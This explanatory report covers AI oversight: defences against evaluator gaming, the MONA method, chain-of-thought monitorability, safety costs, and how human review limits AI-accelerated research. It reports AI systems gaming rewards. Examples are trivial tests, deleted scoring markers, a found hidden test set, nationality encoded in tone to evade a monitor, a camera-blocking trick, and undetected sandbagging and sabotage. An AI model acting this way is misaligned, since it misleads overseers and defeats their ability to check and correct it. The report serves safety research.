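Whether the system being graded can affect the evaluator matters more than whether an AI wrote the test. If a test is fixed and the system can't change it, its faults stay the same, so people can find a fault, repair it and rescore every earlier version. This works for AI-written tests too, as Li and colleagues showed when they repaired the frozen graders in VeriEvolve. If the system can change the test during the search, rescoring old versions with the new test would only repeat any error that the change introduced.

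Who writes the evaluator still matters even if nobody can tamper with it, because an evaluator written by a model similar to the one being graded may miss the same faults. So people need some evidence about the evaluator from outside that family of models, such as human labels, formal proof checks or the results of physical experiments.

### Comparing the defences

Hidden tests are the most direct defence against ordinary noise. In the first example above, the winner scored about 3.5, but on fresh tests with independent errors it would score about 1.8 on average, which is its true value. A large drop on the hidden test is a useful warning, but the score won't drop if both tests share a flaw, such as a grader that rewards long answers. Developers can also make a hidden test less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between versions. The test also has to be inaccessible, because an agent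 that can run code may be able to find it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with some of METR's hidden tests.

Using several independent judges can reduce the error before selection. If four judges grade each of the 100 candidates and their errors are independent, their average score has a quarter of the error variance of a single judge's score. The true value of the winner rises from about 1.8 to about 2.2, close to the 2.5 that perfect grading would achieve. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges raise it to only about 2.0, and adding more would never raise it above about 2.05. When judges share errors, adding one that differs from the rest helps more than adding many similar ones.

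Rotation, or changing the evaluator during the search, helps against exploits that keep earning high scores for a long time. Baldo and colleagues used a form of it to counter the decline they had observed. A language model periodically read recent outputs and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and a judge then applied the penalties to every output. Training could continue longer, and results on outside benchmarks improved. The method still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits already found, which suggests that a single repair would not have been enough.

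Rotating evaluators can also lead to an endless cycle of exploits and fixes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* finds that AI-written patches and self-criticism often close only shallow exploits, so new loopholes keep appearing after each patch. Rotation offers little protection if the replacement evaluators share a weakness or if the system has learned how to exploit evaluators in general.

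Developers can test for cheating with tasks that no honest system could pass. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, in which the tests for a programming task contradict its written instructions. An agent can pass all the tests only by violating the instructions, so a pass reveals cheating even if no one has found the exploit. But a system might recognise such a task and behave well only on that task. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment.

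The remaining defence is to keep part of the loop out of the system's reach, so that it cannot edit that part. This addresses tampering more directly than the other methods, but protecting the scoring code alone is not enough. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent gamed a score by removing markers that the scoring function depended on, and the researchers could see this only because they had an intact record of its changes. The evaluator's inputs, the logs and the power to stop a run therefore need the same protection. People also have to check who wrote the protected code, since locking an AI-written monitor in place would preserve any blind spot it has.

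An evaluator can be inaccurate even when it is perfectly protected from tampering. An agent that writes papers to suit a reviewer's tastes can score well without tampering with the reviewer, so protection against tampering has to be combined with independent judges and fresh tests. Each of these takes extra computing or human time, and some also rule out training methods that would raise the score faster.

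## How much capability is lost when training is restricted for the sake of oversight?

Some training methods make an AI system more capable but harder to supervise, so avoiding them means giving up some capability. Researchers have begun to measure this loss, mostly in small experiments. In some cases the restricted system earned less reward in training but did better at the task people cared about.

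### Reading the cost off a frontier

A fair comparison gives every supervision design the same computing budget, including the computing that judges and monitors use, and records two results for each. One is performance on a held-out test. The other is safety, for example the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the design stops. Suppose the owners of the coding agent from the first section try three designs:

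| Design | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Harmful changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests only | 70 | 60% |
| Automatic tests, plus an independent AI judge with a veto | 64 | 90% |
| Automatic tests, plus a person who reads the agent's own summary | 58 | 80% |

The design with the human reader is worse than the one with the AI judge on both measures, so the owners have no reason to choose it on these grounds. The other two designs are on the frontier, meaning no available design beats them on both measures. If the owners need to stop at least 85% of harmful changes, only the AI judge qualifies, and choosing it means giving up 70 − 64 = 6 tasks. If they need to stop 95%, none of the designs is good enough, and we can't tell from the table how many tasks would be lost at that level of safety.

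An owner who had never tried the AI judge would conclude that stopping 80% of harmful changes means losing 12 tasks. A measured loss in capability therefore applies to the designs that someone has tried, and a better design may reduce it.

If 8 of the first design's 70 passes came from reward hacking, its agent solved only 62 tasks, and the AI judge doesn't reduce capability. The measured difference could also be due to chance. If the tasks are independent, each design would have to be tested on about 1,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 64%.

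### Limiting an agent to plans its overseer understands

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most tasks take several actions, so ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that follow it. For the action at step i, it maximises the expected value of

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This is how agents learn long plans, including plans that nobody understands. It also means that an early action can corrupt a later evaluation and get the credit for the higher score.

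Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. After each action, the agent receives its immediate reward, rᴵ, and an approval score, rᴬ, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training then maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ

for that action. Whatever happens later has no effect on its credit. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgments or even a whole research team, but must not base the approval on what the action actually led to.

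Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn up to 1 point for being correct, and the code earns up to 1 point for passing them. Easy and thorough tests are equally correct, so both earn 1 point, but the agent's code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the tests with the points the code earns, so easy tests get 2.0 points, thorough tests get 1.6, and the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA doesn't credit the tests with the code's points, so both kinds get 1 point and the agent has no reason to prefer either, unless the overseer considers thoroughness when approving the tests.

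Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns a memorised answer.

### What MONA cost in experiments

The first experiment closely resembled this example. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. They told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned a high reward by writing correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Agents in both groups tried writing trivial tests during training,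 but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced the behavior.

In the second experiment, the model had to judge loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that whether an applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time.

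Over five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' performance fell sharply, while that of the MONA agents stayed the same.

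The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, which they were supposed to ignore. That information accounted for the whole accuracy gap of up to 30 percentage points, which could look like a loss of capability if MONA were judged by reward alone.

The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding outcomes can teach a model to encode information, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment.

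In the third experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a simple grid. It gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent did not learn this trick, which can earn more than the intended route. For example, if the intended route takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15, the intended route earns 0.95 points and the trick earns 1.85.

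In the same toy world, Farquhar and colleagues also tried versions between the two methods, in which training credits an action with the next few rewards and relies on approval to account for later effects. Crediting more future rewards tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead by itself to do well.

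### Why the overseer's foresight becomes the limit

A MONA agent learns a long plan only if the overseer approves of each step in advance. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would see no reason to approve of it.

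The agent can still become better than its overseer. Recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one, and an agent that takes a recognisably good step every time could outperform people who don't. But it can't learn from the success of a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see.

Developers can loosen this limit by changing how the overseer decides what to approve. The strictest overseer approves only steps that fit a plan it could complete itself. A more permissive one predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, or delegates that prediction to a team or a prediction market. It could also simulate the rest of the task and score the result, but this brings back some of the original problem. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries. If the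 overseer waits for the real outcome before judging a step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first try more monitoring. They expect MONA to become worthwhile when a mistake could do great harm and systems find strategies that people can't evaluate.

This restriction would probably make self-improving systems much less capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes because people can't reliably predict which ones will help, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the later success of its descendants, which is close to the opposite of MONA. A strict version of MONA would replace these measurements with people's forecasts. A looser version might use tests to measure how well the next version performs and require human approval only for its longer-term effects.

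### The price of readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring software can read it for signs of cheating or deception. To keep it useful for this purpose, developers may have to give up some ways of training and building models.

One restriction is to avoid grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. If graders penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing that it intends to. OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, but this is hard to do consistently. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its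 ability to monitor them, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

The rule against grading a model's reasoning may limit capability, because feedback on reasoning can make a model better. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites research by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone. Closer supervision raised capability in that case, so a developer who never grades the reasoning may lose some of that gain.

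Another option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. In some, the researchers change the model's environment and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers.

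The measure is the share of positive cases the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI trained a series of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing in the initial training of some as of others, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its behaviour was easier to predict. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

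OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two drawbacks of replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. One is the extra computing the smaller model needs to match the larger model's capability. The other is a small loss of capability when both models use the same amount of computing, because the larger model could also use the extra computing to reason for longer. OpenAI describes the exchange as slightly less capability for far more monitorability.

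The researchers trained each model only once and tested capability in mathematics, science and coding, the fields they had used in training. They also did not account for the longer wait for an answer. This wait could matter more in a self-improving system, because each version has to finish its work before the next can build on it.

Restricting a model's design may sacrifice the most capability. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped Transformer", which passes information through the same group of layers several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. A developer who ruled out this design might therefore need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance.

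Those savings come from research on looped models in general, and Astra's may be smaller. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, have said the company limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, had already warned that a model that reasons in internal numerical states hides some of its thinking even if nobody trains it to. The paper also suggests studying hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible.

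### Astra became harder to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, but warned that larger ones might. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected.

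The cause is unclear. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on a model's design. OpenAI says preserving readable reasoning remains a core goal, and that it also needs ways to examine a model's alignment without relying on the model's chain of thought.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, they could have fallen because Astra misbehaved less or because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. For example, if both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of the older model's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour.

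OpenAI says in the overview that it now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost", but it gives no figure. Monitoring is easier to accept than a restriction on training, because it doesn't make the finished model less capable. A developer can also reduce monitoring later, whereas a model that has learned to reason illegibly may be harder to fix.

### The safety tax

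A safety tax is the general ability a model loses when it is trained to behave more safely. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines models that first learn to reason through hard problems and then receive safety training. Learning to reason made the models less safe, and safety training restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning as

Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before safety training)

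where J is performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, its size is the tax. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has paid 5 points.

The paper attributes the entire drop from 60% to 55% to safety training, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop the safety content caused. Any extra training on unfamiliar material may make a model worse at what it learned earlier. Researchers could measure this effect by taking a copy of the model from before safety training and giving it the same amount of training on harmless examples of similar length. If the copy fell to 57%, the safety content would account for only 2 of the 5 points.

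Some definitions assume that the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The evidence it cites is less absolute. Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback reduced ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging the parameters of different models worked best among the remedies they tested. The survey concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

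Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss of capability during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and other research that found a better balance with shorter reasoning examples. *SAVeR²* proposes training first on examples of reasoning about safety, then using reinforcement learning on moderately difficult prompts with rewards that developers can verify. It aims to improve safety without reducing general ability. If methods like these work, the early measurements partly reflect crude training, much as the design with the human reader exaggerated the loss of capability from safety in the example above.

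Small losses in capability are easy to miss. The capability check in the study by Chen and colleagues was too small to reliably detect the drops in instruction-following.

Safety training doesn't have to make a model less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A filter that refused everything suspicious would improve only the first result. But Astra is also more capable overall, so the comparison doesn't show how safety training alone affected its usefulness.

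### When does more autonomy leave people no worse off?

An agent has to choose when to ask permission, since always asking wastes people's time and never asking may do harm. Overman and Bayati study this choice as a game. A fixed, already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer on top of it decides whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and a human simultaneously decides whether to "trust" or "oversee".

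| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human may approve it, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical, and to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily. They prove that, under two conditions, in any situation where acting alone is at least as good for the agent as asking, it is also at least as good for the human.

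Let V be the total reward that each side can expect. In the game,

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent)

V(human) = Φ + U(human)

where Φ is a part that both share. The first condition is that the agent's own behaviour can't affect U(agent), and the human's can't affect U(human). Games with this structure are called Markov potential games. If only the agent changes its behaviour, its gain must then come entirely from Φ, and the human receives the same gain.

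The agent's behaviour can still affect U(human), so the proof also assumes that U(human) does not fall when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. The total change in U(human) is then the sum of two non-negative changes.

The second condition could easily fail. Suppose reviewers stay competent by answering the agent's questions. If the agent acts alone, the time saved raises Φ by 1, but the reviewers' lost practice lowers U(human) by 3. The agent then gains 1, while the human has a net loss of 2.

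The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human exactly the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other by the same amount. The shared reward they use subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing, so the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. They also describe a version based on shutdown that meets the conditions without identical rewards. They present the conditions as requirements for a designer to build in, without assuming that they hold naturally.

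Small departures from a shared reward weaken the guarantee considerably. If each side's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can cost the human up to

4κ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and κ at only 0.05, the possible loss is 20. In their grid experiment, asking once costs 0.1.

Another theorem limits the loss of capability. If each human correction reduces the expected task reward by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this allows a loss of 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal in the grid. The real loss should usually be much smaller, because the bound allows for a correction at every step. If the human shuts the system down, the bound holds only when stopping loses almost no reward.

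In the grid experiment, the fixed agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human could recognise dangerous moves but didn't know the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. As the agent learned when to ask and the human learned when to oversee, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. An overseer much less capable than the agent can therefore be useful if it can recognise danger.

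The other experiment had 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, often with incomplete instructions. One 30-billion-parameter language model made the agent's choices and another played the human. In ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. But the researchers had built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing always led to a safe result at risky points. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to check, but no real person had to judge whether an action was safe.

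### Costs in systems that improve themselves

None of these experiments measured the cost of a restriction in a system that rewrites itself. MONA's results come from a small language model on two-step tasks and from a gridworld. OpenAI measured its monitorability tax on models trained for the purpose, and the safety tax work compares a model before and after safety training. In the Oversight Game, the underlying agent never changes, so neither the theorem nor the experiments cover an agent that alters its own goals or gains new abilities nobody has classified as safe or unsafe.

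A small loss of capability in one round of training could become a large one if improvements build on each other. Suppose each new version is 10% more capable than the last, on some suitable scale, and a restriction cuts each gain to 9%. After 50 rounds, the restricted system would be only about 63% as capable as the unrestricted one. Existing systems level off instead of growing like this, so the difference might be smaller, and a restricted system might even catch up.

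A restriction could also be worth more after 50 rounds of self-improvement than after one. Without it, the system might keep an agent like the unrestricted one in MONA's programming experiment, and that agent would write its successors.

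## How much does human review slow AI research done by AI?

Human review takes up a growing share of a project's time as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them reading code, checking results and approving changes. If AI does the rest of the work 12 times faster, that work takes 7.5 days instead of 90, but the reviews still take 10. The project now takes 17.5 days, so it runs about 5.7 times faster instead of 12.

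In general, let h be the share of the original working time that stays with people, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. If the original work took one unit of time, the new work takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. The table uses s = 12, which comes from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity and is probably too high.

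| Share of the work that stays human (h) | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if AI were infinitely fast | People's share of the new total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | No limit | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 10 | 57% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 84% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 92% |

Once AI is fast, reducing the human share of the work speeds up research more than making the AI faster. If people do 30% of the work, doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speed-up only from 2.8 to 3.0 times, while halving the human share raises it to 4.5 times. A company in a hurry therefore has more reason to cut review as its AI improves.

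But review isn't the only thing that AI can't speed up. Suppose that 10 of the original 100 days went on review and another 20 on waiting for experiments to run. AI shrinks the remaining 70 days to 5.8, so the project takes 35.8 days, a speed-up of 2.8. Removing review would cut this to 25.8 days, a speed-up of 3.9. Most of the gap between 2.8 and 12 comes from the experiments.

### What the formula leaves out

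The formula assumes that the AI stops while people review its work. If reviewers checked one change while the AI wrote the next, and the two overlapped perfectly, the first project would take 10 days instead of 17.5. But a reviewer might reject a change after the AI has built on it. This is worse in a self-improving system, where a faulty version may have written all the later ones.

It also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for someone to respond. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. We can't work out h from that figure, since an intervention could take a minute or an hour. If a six-hour task needs ten minutes of a person's attention, the human share is under 3%. But if the agent asks for help at night and the person answers eight hours later, the task takes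 more than twice as long.

The value of h also changes with the amount of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

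If each unit of research required a fixed amount of human work and a fixed amount of code, code output could rise eightfold only if human work had taken up at most one-eighth of the original time. If human work took up more than that, people must now be spending less time on each line, or the same research must now involve more code.

A team can also change what it does when coding gets faster. Thomas Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that eight times as much code implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if researchers always spend half their time on coding, and coding and their other work can partly replace each other, an eightfold gain in coding might multiply research output by √8, about 2.8.

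Kwa's argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A reader of his note objected that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas but may find good ones about as often as before. The note is itself an example of limited human review, because Claude checked its mathematics and no second person did.

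Finally, the formula includes the time that review takes but not the time it saves. According to METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Without review, those changes would have counted as progress, and someone would have had to repair or remove many of them later. The time saved on those repairs and removals should be subtracted from the time that review takes.

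### Reviewing only a sample

People can save most of this time by checking only some of the changes. Suppose they review a random share q, and have a chance d of noticing a flaw in a change that they review. The chance that they catch any particular flaw is qd, so the chance that k independent flaws all slip through is

(1 − qd)^k

If reviewers check 10% of changes and notice half the flaws in those, each flaw has a 5% chance of being caught. With 20 flaws, the chance that reviewers find none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

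This means reviewers have a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw, which may be enough to make the owners stop and investigate. But on average they will catch only one flaw in 20. Random sampling is much better at revealing that a system often makes mistakes than at stopping any particular mistake. If a single bad change could disable the logs or let the agent out of its sandbox, a 95% chance of missing it is far too high.

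In the 100-day project, reviewing a tenth of the changes would take one day instead of ten. The project would take 8.5 days, about half as long as with full review. On average, 19 of the 20 flaws would go undetected, compared with 10 under full review. Because the project would also be shorter, nearly four times as many undetected flaws would enter the system per day.

The 36% figure assumes that the flaws are independent, but an AI system may make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reviewers can recognise the repeated mistake, and that if they can, they catch it in every change they review. On average, they still catch half the flaws in the changes they review, but the chance that all 20 flaws go undetected rises from 36% to 56%.

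Reviewing the riskiest changes catches more flaws than reviewing changes at random. If software could pick out the riskiest 10% of changes, and these contained 80% of the flaws, the same amount of human work would catch eight of every 20 flaws instead of one. But the selection software would then need protection too. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities in each. An agent that could exploit one of these might keep its riskiest changes from being selected for review.

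### METR's study of Anthropic

None of these calculations shows how fast AI research is actually going. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing used in training, headcount and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

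Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and says METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

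The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible reason for the lower all-developer figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

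Some of the evidence also comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test for themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump in capability, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

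METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain, and it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. On that simple reading, Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

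Anthropic told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers, not by doing research autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* likewise reports that human researchers remain in control. The doubling therefore happened while people still directed the work, which is evidence that human direction doesn't prevent rapid progress. But the study had no version of Anthropic without human direction to compare against, so it can't show how much faster the work would have gone.

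### Why employees' estimates are so much higher

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What someone measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic employees' output with Claude Mythos Preview, by their own estimate in March 2026 (median) | 4 times |
| Anthropic employees' productivity with its best internal model, by their own estimate in October 2026 (average) | About 12 times |
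| Value of technical workers' output, by their own estimate in early 2026 (median) | 1.4–2 times |
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks since October 2025, against its earlier rate | 1.9 times |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express, it is double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for shared computers.

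METR had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold median from its 130 respondents. The lower range in the table comes from a survey of 349 technical workers in METR's *Featured Research*, and METR has doubts about that range too.

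Controlled trials, by contrast, can underestimate the benefit of AI. When a trial forbids AI on some tasks, developers may hold back the tasks on which AI would help them most. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

An outside estimate from before Mythos's release was also much lower than the employees'. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic.

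Putting these numbers into the formula would give a poor estimate of the time people spend on review. If s were 12 and AI made overall progress 1.7 times faster, h would be about 56%, so more than half of the original work would still be running at its old speed. But that figure would also reflect waiting for experiments and any tendency for discoveries to get harder, and it would be too high if employees exaggerate their gains.

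### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

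Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

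Anthropic's earlier account gives critics some reason to want outside evidence. The company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

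The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but such estimates can affect which safeguards a company applies. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A company that reports its own speed is evaluating itself, and METR could correct Anthropic's public account only because Anthropic gave it access to the private account.

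METR may also have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's index favours tasks that a program or language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Reviewing an unfamiliar change for safety is closer to this messier work. If AI improves faster at producing changes than at helping people check them, review will take up more of the total time.

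### Could review stop a runaway?

Whether recursive self-improvement fades or sustains itself depends on how much each gain in AI speeds up further research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of whether this feedback could sustain acceleration by itself.

The formula for human review shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose every 1% increase in the speed of research makes AI work 1.5% faster. If AI did all the research, a 10% gain in speed would lead to a further gain of 15%, then 22.5%, and so on.

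If people keep 10% of the original work and AI does the rest 12 times faster, AI's part takes 43% of the total time, so making that part 1% faster speeds up research by only about 0.43%. The same 10% gain leads to a further 6.4%, then about 4%, and the gains soon shrink toward zero. They shrink even faster if people keep 30% of the work.

A fixed amount of human review can therefore turn a runaway process into one that levels off. This is a drawback for research speed but a benefit for someone worried about loss of control. The effect lasts only while the amount of review stays fixed, and the pressure to reduce it grows as review takes up more of the total time.

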